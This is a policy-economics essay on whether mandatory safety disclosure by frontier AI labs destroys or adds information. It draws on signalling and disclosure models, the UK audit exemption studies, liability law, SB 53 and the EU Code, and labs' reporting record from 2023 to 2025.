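If labs withhold warnings, a government could reward them for warning, with money or protection from penalties. In the example above, lab A's benefit of 4 consists of a reward of 3.25 and the 0.75 that making an accident less likely is worth to lab A. The table shows the effect of changing the reward. If no lab could warn, the probability of an accident would be 3.6%.

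| Reward for reporting | Labs with evidence that report it (advanced / other) | Public warnings after which lab B accelerates | Change in accident probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% / 5% | 11% | −0.02 |
| 1.725 | 11% / 18% | 38% | −0.04 |
| 3.25 | 18% / 28% | 61% | −0.02 |
| 6.25 | 33% / 50% | 100% | +0.08 |
| 3.25, with a confidential channel | 31% / 33% | 8% | −0.16 |

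A larger reward brings out more warnings, and lab B responds by accelerating after more of them. Until lab B is accelerating every time, the share of warnings that come from advanced labs stays at exactly 60%. An official who reviewed the published warnings would find them just as accurate as before and from the same mix of labs, and would miss the fact that each one now sets off more racing. (If there are many rivals with different costs, the share rises a little, but less than it would if they didn't react.)

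When a lab gets no outside reward for warning, a voluntary warning always makes an accident less likely. A lab whose only motive is to prevent an accident won't pay to publish a warning that would cause more accidents than it prevents. If there is an outside reward, the lab may publish such a warning anyway to get it. A modest reward can still help if the lab would bear only a small part of the harm from an accident, because it would otherwise warn too rarely.

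The last row adds a confidential channel, through which a lab can tell defenders about the danger without lab B finding out. The channel reaches fewer defenders, so each report prevents fewer accidents, but the total reduction in risk is more than six times as large. If lab B kept accelerating after most public warnings, every advanced lab would report confidentially, and the remaining public warnings would come from labs that aren't worth accelerating to catch. Lab B therefore accelerates after only 8% of public warnings. About a third of the advanced labs that report use the confidential channel, and the rest can now warn in public with less risk that lab B will accelerate.

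If a rule made labs publish every dangerous finding, advanced labs could no longer withhold theirs. Lab B would know that 70% of the findings came from advanced labs and, as Ding notes, would accelerate every time one was published. In the example, this would raise the probability of an accident by 0.2 percentage points. The harm would come from the rival learning more, since no information would be lost. But the result depends on Ding's assumption that, once a danger exists, acceleration adds four percentage points of risk and defenders remove only three. If those two numbers were swapped, the mandate would make an accident less likely.

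### When readers misjudge what they read

In the models so far, readers understand a report perfectly. A customer who skims a hundred pages may form too high or too low an opinion of the lab. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) adds such errors to the cost model. The errors encourage mediocre labs to publish, because readers may mistake them for good ones.

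In the extreme case, readers learn nothing from the text and see only that a lab has published. As before, quality is evenly spread across labs and publishing costs 0.2. Wherever the threshold $t$ lies, the labs above it have an average quality of $(1+t)/2$ and those below it $t/2$, so publishing raises a lab's value by exactly 0.5. That is more than the cost, so every lab publishes, compared with only 60% when readers understood the reports. Readers still value every lab at 0.5, and a mandate would make no difference because every lab already reports voluntarily.

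Counting reports is therefore a poor way to measure either how much readers know or how much disclosure costs. Bertomeu and colleagues find that when firms' qualities follow a bell curve, all firms publish as long as the cost is below a critical level. Above that level there are two equilibria, one in which few firms publish and one in which many do. In the equilibrium where many publish, a higher cost leads to more reporting, because firms will pay it only if silence looks worse than before, and silence looks worse when only the very worst firms are silent. This may explain why studies disagree about whether proprietary costs discourage disclosure, though researchers usually can't observe which equilibrium they are looking at.

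Bertomeu and colleagues then let firms decide in secret how hard their reports are to interpret, and let a certifier set the price of a certificate. Firms make their reports as obscure as possible. About 86% of them pay a fee of 1.85 standard deviations of firm value for a certificate that reveals only that they bought it, because readers would otherwise group them with the worst 14%. The model's main application is environmental and social ratings, which companies buy widely even though critics call them unreliable, but a safety report full of boilerplate would work the same way. A mandate would destroy information in this case, because every firm would have an empty certificate and readers could no longer identify the worst 14% by their silence.

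## Costly signals: when choosing to report is the message

A report can persuade readers who cannot check it if they know that a careless lab would have found it too expensive to produce. Michael Spence developed this idea in 1973 to explain why employers value degrees. In his model, a degree may teach nothing useful for the job, but less able students find it harder to earn. If the difference in difficulty is large enough, only the more able students find a degree worth the effort, and employers can pay graduates more without knowing what they studied. Economists call an action like earning the degree a costly signal.

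In the cost model of Jovanovic and Verrecchia, every lab pays the same amount to publish, and the better labs publish because they have better news. In a signalling model, all labs want customers to think they are careful, but careless labs have to pay more to give that impression, so readers can judge whether a lab is careful by whether it is willing to pay.

### A report that careless labs can't afford

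Suppose half of all labs are careful. A lab earns 2 if customers are certain it is careful, 1 if they think the odds are even, and 0 if they are certain it is careless. A serious safety report costs a careful lab 0.5, because the lab has already run the tests and only has to write them up. The same report costs a careless lab 3, because the lab still has to run the tests and fix any problems they reveal.

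A careful lab that publishes gains 2 from being thought careful and bears a reporting cost of 0.5, for a net gain of 1.5. A careless lab would gain the same 2 but bear a cost of 3, for a net loss of 1, so it stays silent and gets 0. Only careful labs publish, and a reader who sees a report can raise the probability that the lab is careful from 50% to 100%. This separating outcome is possible whenever being thought careful is worth more than the report costs a careful lab and less than it costs a careless one.

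The labs would not all stay silent. If they did, each would earn 1, the value of an average reputation. A careless lab could not do better by publishing, since even the most favourable reaction from readers would leave it with −1. Readers could therefore infer that an unexpected report came from a careful lab, so a careful lab would publish one and earn 1.5.

Now suppose a law obliges every lab to publish. Readers have only the text to go on, and they think it looks good in 90% of careful labs' reports and 40% of careless labs' reports. After a good-looking report, the probability that the lab is careful is

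$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 0.69$$

After a bad-looking report, the probability that a lab is careful is 0.14. A reader who used to label every lab correctly now mislabels a quarter of them. The average revenue of careful labs falls from 2 to 1.27, while that of careless labs rises from 0 to 0.73.

Under the law, a serious report still costs a careless lab 3, but the lab now publishes because silence is illegal, so readers can't infer anything from the fact that it published. The law has this effect only if the fine for silence is large. With a fine below 1, every careless lab would rather break the law than publish, and its silence would still reveal that it is careless. For all of them to publish, the fine has to exceed 2.27, which is more than a reputation for being careful is worth.

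Labs are more likely to look for a document that takes little effort and satisfies the law. Disclosure then remains a signal only if readers can tell that document from a serious report.

The signal may also have disappeared before the law took effect. Suppose a careless lab can imitate a serious report for 0.8, and readers can't distinguish the imitation from a real one. If every lab publishes, each earns 1. The careless lab keeps 0.2, more than the 0 it would get by staying silent, so both types publish voluntarily and the choice to publish carries no information for a mandate to destroy.

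At costs between these two, only some careless labs imitate the careful ones. If imitation costs 1.5, careless labs keep joining in until a report is worth only 1.5 to its publisher, which happens when 75% of the labs publishing are careful.

| Cost of imitation | Careless labs that publish voluntarily | Share of published reports that come from careful labs | Labs a reader labels correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
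| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 75% | 83% |
| 1.2 | 67% | 60% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The table assumes that readers learn nothing from the text, so a mandate would reduce every figure in the last column to 50%. (If readers could judge the text as well as in the earlier example, about a fifth of careless labs would give up imitating when the cost is 0.8, and a mandate would destroy that small clue.) Opponents of a mandate therefore need to show that careless labs find a serious report costly to imitate, not just that careful labs publish.

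### Hiring someone who might find the problem

Audits are one reason the same document might be riskier for a bad company to issue than for a good one. Melumad and Thoman (1990), in *On Auditors and the Courts in an Adverse Selection Setting*, modelled a lender who can't tell which borrowers are likely to go bankrupt, and an auditor who can help distinguish them. The auditor decides how hard to work and what to report, and either the lender or the borrower can sue if they doubt the report. Even if every borrower pays the same fee, the auditor might expose a risky one.

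Suppose an outside evaluator charges every lab 0.5 and always clears the careful ones. If it catches 80% of careless labs, a careless lab that hires it has a 20% chance of earning 2. That chance is worth 0.4, less than the fee, so careless labs don't hire the evaluator. If it catches only 60% of them, the chance is worth 0.8, so they do hire it. Hiring the evaluator is therefore a reliable sign of care only if the evaluator catches at least 75% of careless labs.

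But an evaluator whose clients are all careful has little reason to check them closely, and once it stops, careless labs will start to hire it. Legal liability limits this problem. Melumad and Thoman found that raising the damages an auditor might have to pay gives lenders better information and moves borrowing costs closer to what they would be if lenders knew everything. They suggest courts may have grounds to make auditors pay more than the actual loss.

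If the law requires every borrower to have an audit, a lender can still learn from the auditor's report but no longer from the borrower's decision to hire an auditor. To find out whether that loss matters, researchers need a case in which companies gain or lose the choice to be audited while the audits stay the same.

### What happened when Britain made audits optional

The United Kingdom came close to providing one. From 1967 to 1994 it required every private company to have an independent accountant audit its annual accounts. It then exempted the smallest companies and raised the size limits in steps. Dedman, Kausar and Lennox (2013), in *The Demand for Audit in Private Firms*, describe the largest increase, which took effect on 30 January 2004. A company could now drop its audit if it met two of three conditions: sales of no more than £5.6 million, assets of no more than £2.8 million,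 and no more than 50 employees. It still had to file its accounts publicly, so outsiders could see whether it was still being audited.

Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, used this change to test whether the old rule had suppressed information. They followed the credit ratings of 5,139 companies that had been free to choose since 2004. An outside agency rated how likely each company was to repay its debts, on a 100-point scale. Lennox gives the numbers of companies and their audit fees in ISCA's *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits*, an article for Singapore's accountants. The changes in ratings also appear in *SME accounting requirements*, a research review by the English accountants' institute (ICAEW).

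| | Companies that kept the audit | Companies that dropped it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,440 | 1,699 |
| Average audit fee in 2003, when audits were compulsory | £5,680 | £4,270 |
| Change in rating once audits were voluntary | up 2 points | down 4 points |
| What the agency could newly learn | The company wants an audit | The company doesn't want one |
| What the agency lost | Nothing | An auditor's check on the accounts |

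The companies that kept the audit matter most for this test. They had an auditor in both 2003 and 2004, so the agency had as much reason to trust their accounts as before, but in 2004 they could have refused. Their ratings still rose after Lennox and Pittman allowed for changes in the economy and in each company's size and performance. The two extra points are therefore an estimate of the choice information that the mandate had been suppressing.

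The result for companies that dropped the audit is harder to interpret, because the agency learned that they didn't want an auditor and also lost the auditor's check. Lennox and Pittman attribute the four-point fall to both changes.

The choice may account for most of it. If the ratings were right on average in both years, information from the choice could raise one group's ratings only by lowering the other's. A gain of two points for each of 3,440 companies would require a loss of about four points for each of the other 1,699, which is what happened. These figures are rounded, though, so the missing audit could still account for a point or so of the loss. In another study of the 2004 change, summarized by ICAEW, Dedman and Kausar found that companies without an audit reported gains sooner and losses later than companies with one, which gave lenders good reason to trust unaudited accounts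 less.

Overall, the gap between the two groups widened by about 6 points, but some differences between them were already visible under the mandate. ICAEW infers that companies gave some sign of their quality even when all of them had to have audits.

Even when audits were compulsory, companies may have revealed something about themselves through the fees they paid. In the last compulsory year, companies that were about to drop the audit paid about a quarter less for it than those that kept it, and the difference remained after Lennox and Pittman controlled for company size and the audit firm used. They conclude that these companies had been complying passively, as cheaply as they could. A careless lab under a disclosure law might similarly hire the cheapest evaluator or assign two people to a job that needs twenty. If readers can see what a lab spends or whom it hires, they can still learn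 something from its choices under a mandate.

### Did lenders act on the signal?

*Real effects of the audit choice* (Kausar, Shroff and White, 2016) used a natural experiment of the same kind to study companies' behaviour and performance rather than their ratings. Once lenders and investors could see that a company had chosen to have an audit, the company borrowed more, invested more, responded more readily to good investment opportunities and performed better. The effects were stronger for companies short of finance and weaker for those with other ways to reassure lenders.

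A frontier lab can reassure people through its past conduct, published research and existing customers, so choosing to publish a safety report should add less reassurance for a famous lab than for a new, unknown one.

Simpler comparisons give larger numbers but are harder to interpret. ICAEW cites a study in which American private companies with audits paid interest rates 0.69 percentage points lower than those without. That figure combines the value of the auditor's check with whatever a company reveals by choosing to be audited, so we can't use it to work out what lenders would lose if every company had to have an audit.

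Taiwan provides a closer parallel to safety reporting. Until 2001 it required private companies above a certain size to file financial statements, and then it made filing voluntary. According to ICAEW, the companies that kept filing had better accounts and governance than those that stopped, and they borrowed more cheaply. But most of them later listed on a stock exchange. They may have been preparing for that all along, in which case their filing reflected their plans to list as much as their quality.

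ICAEW also describes a study of Slovenian companies by Koren and colleagues, which found the opposite. Among small companies with no obvious reason to want an audit, such as a complicated ownership structure or a relationship with a bank, those that chose one paid more for their debt. ICAEW suggests that lenders may have seen these audits as a sign of trouble. A lab that suddenly publishes an unusually long safety report might worry its customers for the same reason.

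The British companies had mixed motives too. Dedman and colleagues followed 6,274 of them for three years. Companies were more likely to keep the audit if they needed to raise capital, had owners or lenders who couldn't easily watch the managers, or bought other services from their auditor. Riskier companies were also more likely to keep it, which doesn't fit well with the theory that risky borrowers avoid auditors. Some of that risk came from assets such as unsold stock and customers' unpaid bills, and a sound company with a lot of these has good reason to let someone check them. But buying tax advice from the same firm is weak evidence about whether a company will repay a loan. These mixed motives may help explain why keeping the audit was worth only two points.

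The share of companies with an audit also kept falling, from 71% in 2004 to 60% in 2005 and 52% in 2006. Some companies that kept their audit in the first year had probably just not got round to cancelling it, so Lennox and Pittman measured the signal while it still partly reflected inertia. Still paying for an audit in 2006 was a more deliberate choice.

### From small British companies to frontier labs

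The British evidence is the most direct support for the claim that a mandate can destroy information, but it comes from a very different setting. Lennox and Pittman studied only private companies, which had sales of a few million pounds. Their results may not apply to public companies, which have many more outside investors and face much more scrutiny. The signal may still work for public companies. In Canada, those that choose not to have an auditor review their interim accounts pay about 0.3% a year more for their debt, according to the University of Edinburgh Business School.

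The usual argument for compulsory audits is also weaker for a small company than for a frontier lab. Lennox explains in the ISCA article that companies may buy too few audits because some of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for them. When hardly anyone outside the company benefits, he thinks it is better to let shareholders decide whether to have one. The readers of a small company's accounts are mostly its owners, bank and suppliers. A frontier lab's safety report may matter to millions of people who will never buy anything from the lab, and the lab has little reason to consider them when deciding how much to test and publish.

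The ratings came from a single agency, so the rise shows that this agency learned something from a company's choice to keep its auditor, or thought it did. It doesn't show that the companies were safer borrowers, or that other readers would have drawn the same conclusion. Credit agencies can also compare thousands of companies and later find out which ones failed to repay, feedback that readers of safety reports rarely get.

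Britain also removed an old mandate, while California has imposed a new one. By 2004 lenders were used to seeing audited accounts from these companies and knew what a company was giving up when it dropped the audit. Under a new disclosure law, readers have no such history for comparison. Companies that have to disclose risks for the first time may also change what they say or do.

The effect of a mandate also depends on what it requires. Under the old British rule, an independent accountant checked every company's accounts, so the accounts remained useful even though companies could no longer choose whether to be audited. SB 53 mainly requires labs to describe their own work. If those descriptions are less reliable than audited accounts, they will do less to make up for any information readers lose when disclosure is no longer a choice. When the British rule ended, a third of the companies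 stopped having audits as soon as they could. Lenders learned something from that decision, but they also lost the auditor's check on 1,699 sets of accounts. Lennox and Pittman's results therefore establish that lenders lost some information under the mandate, but not that they were better informed after it ended.

### When AI makes imitation cheap

The argument depends on a serious report being hard to imitate, and language models make convincing text much easier to write. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models the effect with job applicants who know their own ability and employers who don't. An applicant can write a cover letter alone or pay for AI help, and the employer sees the letter but not how the applicant wrote it. Weaker applicants save more effort by using AI, so they start using it sooner.

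The same model can describe two labs writing safety reports. A reputation for being careful is again worth 2, and half of the labs are careful. Without AI, every 100 pages of convincing detail cost a careful lab 1.25 and a careless lab 2. The careful lab publishes 100 pages, because matching them would cost a careless lab 2, the full value of the reputation.

Suppose a company now sells an AI writing tool for a subscription of 0.6. The tool can draft up to 200 pages, and checking and editing every 100 pages costs a careless lab 0.5 and a careful lab 0.4. A careless lab can produce a 40-page report with the tool for 0.8, the same as it would cost by hand. Once it has subscribed, going from 40 pages to 100 costs it only another 0.3, while a careful lab that still writes by hand would have to spend another 0.5. A 100-page report therefore no longer proves that a lab is careful.

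To be convincing, the careful lab would have to write more than 213 pages, a length at which the tool no longer helps and the old cost difference returns. That would cost 1.07 more than a 40-page report. Customers certain that the lab was careful would pay it only 1 more than they pay an average lab, so the longer report isn't worth writing. Both labs publish 40 pages, and readers can't tell them apart.

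Vaccari proves that this kind of pooling outcome requires two conditions. Let $\pi$ be the share of careful labs, $\Delta$ the value of a careful reputation, $C$ what the shared report costs a careless lab, and $E$ the extra amount a careful lab would have to spend to stand out:

$$C \le \pi\Delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad E \ge (1-\pi)\Delta$$

A careless lab must find an average reputation worth the cost of the report, and a careful lab must find a perfect reputation not worth the cost of standing out. Both conditions hold here, because 0.8 is less than 1 and 1.07 is more than 1. If the shared report costs a careless lab more than an average reputation is worth, some careless labs may file it while the rest don't, as in the middle rows of the imitation table above.

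The tool's price matters as much as its quality. Suppose several companies sell the same tool and competition removes the subscription fee, leaving only a computing charge of 0.1 per 100 pages. Both labs then use AI from the first page, and the careful lab keeps a small cost advantage throughout.

| | Careful lab's report | What it costs the careful lab | Careless lab's report |
|---|---|---|---|
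| No AI | 100 pages | 1.25 | None |
| AI with a subscription of 0.6 | 40 pages | 0.5 | 40 pages |
| AI with no subscription | 240 pages | 1.5 | None |

With no subscription, readers can identify the careful lab again, but the lab has to publish 240 pages and spend more than it did before AI existed. Vaccari shows more generally that AI can do more harm than good even when signals still reveal ability perfectly, because the extra work strong applicants must do to prove themselves can exceed the effort the tool saves.

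Frontier labs can draft reports with their own models and don't pay anyone a subscription, so they may be more likely to produce longer reports than identical short ones. This assumes that a longer report always looks more convincing, but few customers would notice the difference between 200 pages and 240. If there is a limit to how thorough a report can look, and a careless lab can reach it with little effort, the careful and careless labs will both publish voluntarily, and a mandate will again destroy no information.

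Careful labs can also provide evidence that AI can't easily fake. Vaccari's example is a supervised work trial, and a lab could similarly let outside evaluators run their own tests on its AI model. In Vaccari's model, strong applicants rely on this hard evidence first and add written material only if they can't supply enough of it. If a careless lab would have to spend at least 2, in the model's units, to match the available hard evidence, careful labs can distinguish themselves however good the writing tools become. With less evidence than that, some careless labs may still pass as careful.

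Vaccari also finds that requiring more hard evidence can leave the reader knowing less. The company selling the AI tool may respond by repricing and redesigning it for weak applicants instead of strong ones, which turns a separating outcome into a pooling one. That could happen among smaller developers that buy their writing tools, but a frontier lab using its own model has no outside seller to make this change.

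## Testing less: how a duty to disclose can discourage looking for danger

In the models so far, a lab either knew its quality from the start or lacked results by chance. Real labs choose whether to run a test, and they know beforehand whether they will have to publish the result. If the law makes a lab publish every result, the lab can avoid publishing a bad one by not running the test. It has more reason to test when disclosure is voluntary, because it can then publish a good result and withhold a bad one.

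### One test, three rules

Suppose a new AI model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Customers would pay 1 for a model they knew was safe and 0 for one they knew was unsafe. The lab doesn't know which it has, but it can find out with a test that costs 0.2. Customers can't see whether the lab has run the test, though they can verify any result it publishes.

If disclosure is voluntary and customers expect every lab to test, they assume that a silent lab has found its model unsafe, and they offer it nothing. A lab that tests has an even chance of earning 1, so it expects to net 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A lab that doesn't test has no result to show and earns 0. Every lab therefore tests, and customers learn which models are safe, even though half the labs publish nothing.

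Now suppose a law makes labs publish any result they have but leaves testing optional, and inspectors can find every result on file. Customers then know that a silent lab hasn't tested, so they value its model at the average, 0.5. A lab that tests still expects only 0.3, so no lab tests, and customers can't tell the safe models from the unsafe ones.

| Rule | Lab's expected earnings if it tests | If it doesn't test | Models that customers can identify as safe or unsafe |
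|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | 0.3 | 0 | All |
| Duty to disclose results | 0.3 | 0.5 | None |
| Duty to test and disclose results | 0.3 | Not allowed | All |

Adding a duty to test restores the information. Labs would prefer the law without that duty, since each would earn 0.5 instead of 0.3. Legislators therefore shouldn't take a lab's support for a disclosure law as evidence that the law will inform anyone.

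The mandate does this damage only if labs would have tested without it. Suppose disclosure is voluntary but no lab tests, and customers value silence at 0.5. A lab that tests can publish a good result and get 1, or hide a bad one and still get 0.5, so testing gains it 0.25 on average. If a test costs 0.2, labs start testing. If it costs 0.3, no lab would want to be the first to test, although every lab would test if customers already expected it. This may be the case for dangers that few labs have ever tested for, and a duty to disclose would then not discourage any testing.

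### Is the extra testing worth having?

Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, developed the argument that a duty to disclose can discourage sellers from testing dangerous products. Earlier work had reached conflicting conclusions. Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, considered tests that cost nothing. If sellers must disclose results, even a free test is unattractive when a bad result would lose them more money than a good one would earn. In Shavell's 1994 model, tests were costly and mandatory disclosure was always better than voluntary disclosure.

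More testing can be wasteful. In the example above, the test costs 0.2 and only moves money from labs with unsafe models to labs with safe ones. In the lecture notes *Module 13*, Georgiadis gives a similar two-quality version of Shavell's 1994 model and concludes that voluntary disclosure makes sellers' incentives to test inefficient. Tests are more valuable if an unsafe model also harms people who didn't buy it. If that harm is 1, a test that keeps customers from using unsafe models prevents 0.5 of harm on average, at a cost of 0.2.

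Polinsky and Shavell consider a monopolist who can't charge each customer the full value of the product. Customers keep part of the benefit of a test, so under mandatory disclosure the seller will usually test too little. If demand is linear, a test is worth exactly half as much to the seller as to society. Letting the seller hide bad results increases its reward for testing and may correct the shortfall.

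Two of their numerical examples show that either rule can be better. The product does each customer harm worth either 4 or 6. Before subtracting that harm, nine in ten customers value the product at 5 and the rest at 7. Measuring the harm costs half of firms 0.2 and the other half 1.

| | Harm is low in 80% of cases | Harm is low in 25% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a test to the firm: mandatory / voluntary disclosure | 0.22 / 0.53 | 0.175 / 0.218 |
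| Firms that test: mandatory / voluntary | Half / half | None / half |
| Net benefit to society: mandatory / voluntary | 0.79 / 0.70 | 0.15 / 0.163 |

In the first case, the same firms test whether disclosure is voluntary or mandatory. Voluntary disclosure is worse because firms that find high harm hide it and keep selling to people who would be better off without the product. In the second case, most customers refuse to buy an untested product, so hiding a bad result misleads nobody into buying. A good result persuades those customers to buy, but under a mandate no firm runs the test.

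Frontier labs are probably closer to the first case, because most of their customers buy AI models without waiting for a weapons test. A hospital that refuses to use any AI model without good test results is closer to the second.

### Can outsiders tell who has tested?

The argument holds only if inspectors can find out whether a lab has a result and customers can't. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge some tension between these assumptions, but point out that the state can compel testimony under oath and issue subpoenas.

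If inspectors can't find hidden results either, the mandate changes nothing, as in Dye's model. If customers can see which labs have tested, labs won't test even when disclosure is voluntary, because an untested lab can prove it isn't hiding anything and collect 0.5. A mandate therefore discourages testing most when a lab can run a test without its customers knowing but can't hide the result from the government.

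A regulator may gain or lose from seeing a lab's tests. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) models a tester and a decision maker who would agree if they knew a product's true quality, but the decision maker has a higher safety standard. If their disagreement is large enough, both do at least as well with hidden testing and optional disclosure as with visible testing. If it is smaller, hidden testing helps the tester at the decision maker's expense.

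Inspectors usually find some hidden results and miss others. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, show how this affects testing. Suppose 100 labs are silent, of which 50 have not tested and 50 are hiding bad results, and customers value each at 0.25. A test costs 0.2 and has an even chance of a good result, which is worth 1. If a lab can hide a bad result, it can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.2, or about 0.43, from testing, compared with 0.25 from not testing. Now suppose inspectors expose 40 of the 50 hidden results. Most of the 60 labs that are still silent have not tested, so customers value each at 0.42. A lab that tests and hides a bad result now has an 80% chance of being caught, so it can expect only 0.34 from testing and does better by not testing. The inspections discourage testing even without a fine, because they give customers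 less reason to suspect that a silent lab is hiding a bad result.

Dahm and colleagues were writing partly about drug trials. American law requires companies to publish trial results and allows fines of up to $10,000 a day if they don't. It followed scandals such as the one over Vioxx, a painkiller whose maker had failed to warn of its dangers. Campaigners want stricter enforcement. Dahm and colleagues find that enforcement often does more good than harm, but that the best fine may be smaller than the maximum.

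### Reasons to test anyway

Labs also test to improve their products. If a test is worth more than 0.2 to a lab's engineers, the lab will run it under any of the three rules, so a duty to disclose only adds information. A lab that wants to sell a programming assistant has to measure how well its model writes code, and the same tests show something about how well the model could write code for a cyberattack. The lab has less commercial reason to find out whether the model could help someone grow a virus.

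A lab may also be able to repair a model that fails. Suppose an unsafe model can be made safe for 0.3, and customers pay the full price for a repaired one. Even if the lab has to publish everything, it expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.65 from testing, compared with 0.5 from silence. It will test as long as the repair costs less than 0.6. The mandate is therefore most likely to discourage tests for dangers that labs don't know how to fix cheaply.

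The example also assumes that customers will pay half as much for an untested model as for a safe one. A safe result could be worth much more than that if governments or hospitals award large contracts only to labs that have one. If it were worth more than 1.4, labs would test under the mandate despite the risk of having to publish a failure. Dahm and colleagues cite drug sales as evidence that the rewards for quality can be this steep. The most successful tenth of new drugs accounted for 52% of the value of all new drugs.

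Competitors also read the results. Schulte and Friehe (2025), in *Disclosure depends on who listens*, study disclosures of harm that reach both consumers and competitors. In the example, suppose publishing a safe result shows rivals how to catch up. If the lab loses more than 0.6 as a result, it would expect less than 0.2 from the test even if it could hide a failure. It wouldn't run the test, so there would again be no testing for a mandate to discourage.

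Medical devices offer some indirect evidence on whether disclosure discourages testing. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration ended an exemption that had kept some reports of device failures and injuries from the public, and released 6 million of them. Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, found that innovation in the affected markets fell by 17%. Firms reacted mainly to what they learned about competitors' products, and less to losing the ability to withhold their own reports. This is slight evidence against the idea that firms stop investigating once they can't hide what they find. But the study measured innovation, not safety testing, and a company can't prevent an injury report by declining to run a test.

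In *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology*, Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter study firms that must pay to measure their own financial risk. They conclude, more modestly, that a mandate may not increase disclosure, because some of these firms would choose to measure and disclose their risk anyway.

### What liability changes

Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. In the example, customers would pay 1 for any model, because the lab would compensate them if the model turned out to be unsafe. A lab with an unsafe model would receive 1 and pay it back, whether or not it had published the result. Labs would therefore gain nothing by hiding bad news, so Polinsky and Shavell conclude that mandatory and voluntary disclosure are equivalent under strict liability.

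Labs may even want to publish bad news if customers can take precautions. A hospital that knows its AI model makes mistakes with drug doses can check the doses, which reduces the compensation the lab has to pay.

Negligence law makes a firm pay only if it took less care than the law requires. Polinsky and Shavell assume that courts set the right standard for manufacturing and that firms meet it. Firms then never pay damages, so customers bear the harm, and the choice of disclosure rule matters as much as it would without liability. A court could change this by treating the failure to run an obvious test as negligent in itself.

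Even under strict liability, a lab's incentive to test is limited by how much it can pay. If an unsafe model does 1 of harm to bystanders and the lab has to compensate them in full, a test that stops the release saves it 0.5 on average. If the lab would go bankrupt after paying 0.3, the test saves it only 0.15, which is less than the test costs. A pandemic would exceed any lab's assets, so liability gives labs the least reason to test for the worst dangers.

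The EU is extending its no-fault liability for products through a revised Product Liability Directive, which takes effect on 9 December 2026 (Campbell and Fields, 2026, *5 Risks For US Cos. From New EU Product Liability Directive*). In Germany, the new rules cover only products placed on the market from that date (A&O Shearman, *Update on product liability law*). Makers of AI systems can be liable for defects that appear after the sale if they can still update the software, which gives them a reason to keep testing.

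The directive could also make test results risky to have. *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Schroeder, Weiler and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a company refuses a court's order to disclose evidence, the court will presume that its product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The evidence can include test reports, so a lab with a bad result on file may have to give it to the person suing. But courts can also presume in the claimant's favour in cases of "scientific and technical complexity", so having no results won't necessarily protect a lab.

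Penalties can also discourage firms from looking for danger. *Regulation and Responsible Innovation* (2025) models a firm that divides its resources between innovation and investigating a product's possible harms before launch. In the model, fines alone generally don't produce the best outcome, partly because they discourage the firm from investigating.

### Do the AI laws require labs to test?

SB 53 clearly obliges large labs to report on tests they have done, but its duty to test is weaker. Kodama and Chen summarize the law as requiring labs to assess and manage the risks of weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks, serious crimes committed by AI systems, and loss of control. The law does this through a safety framework that each lab writes for itself. The framework must describe how the lab assesses catastrophic risk, so a lab can't leave out assessment, but it can promise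 an undemanding one. For risks from internal use, the lab must send the state a summary of "any assessment", so a lab that made no assessment has nothing to send.

The EU Code requires its signatories to test new AI models and report the results. They must also have qualified outside evaluators test each model, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days before release. It also calls for adequate computing power, staff and access to the model, which may include a version with most safeguards removed. This is close to the third rule in the first table, except that customers may see only a summary of the results, or nothing.

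A duty to test also restores little information if labs can choose easy tests. *Test Design* finds that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate, and that a higher passing standard could leave buyers better informed. Suppose half of all models are safe, and a lab meets its duty with a test that all safe models and 80% of unsafe ones pass. A model that passes then has a 56% chance of being safe, only slightly higher than the 50% chance for an untested model.

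## Did voluntary safety reports separate careful labs from careless ones?

Whether SB 53 could have destroyed information carried by labs' choices to disclose depends on how labs behaved before it took effect, mainly from 2023 to 2025. By the end of that period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all had a safety framework, so having one no longer distinguished them. They still differed in which tests they reported, how promptly and in how much detail, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google generally reported more than other labs. It is harder to establish that these three were also more careful, because most outside ratings rely on what labs publish about themselves.

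### Promises and missing reports

The practice grew partly out of promises to governments. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, told the White House they would test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report publicly on their safety. Nine more companies signed later. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major American labs promised world leaders they would maintain and follow safety frameworks.

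Some labs published their safety frameworks late or not at all. xAI published a draft in February 2025 that was mostly placeholders, and a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The Chinese labs DeepSeek and Alibaba had published no framework by November 2025, when researchers finished collecting evidence for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades labs on their safety practices.

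Even the leading labs published reports on individual models less consistently than frameworks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. That September, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) described civil society groups' concerns that Google was releasing new models in a way that failed to meet its commitments. Both labs published detailed reports on other models, so a reader who treated every missing report as a sign of carelessness would have reached inconsistent conclusions about each lab.

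### Three outside gradings

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Most of the questions have little to do with safety. Thirty-four are about the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, and only ten are directly about its risks and the safeguards built into it.

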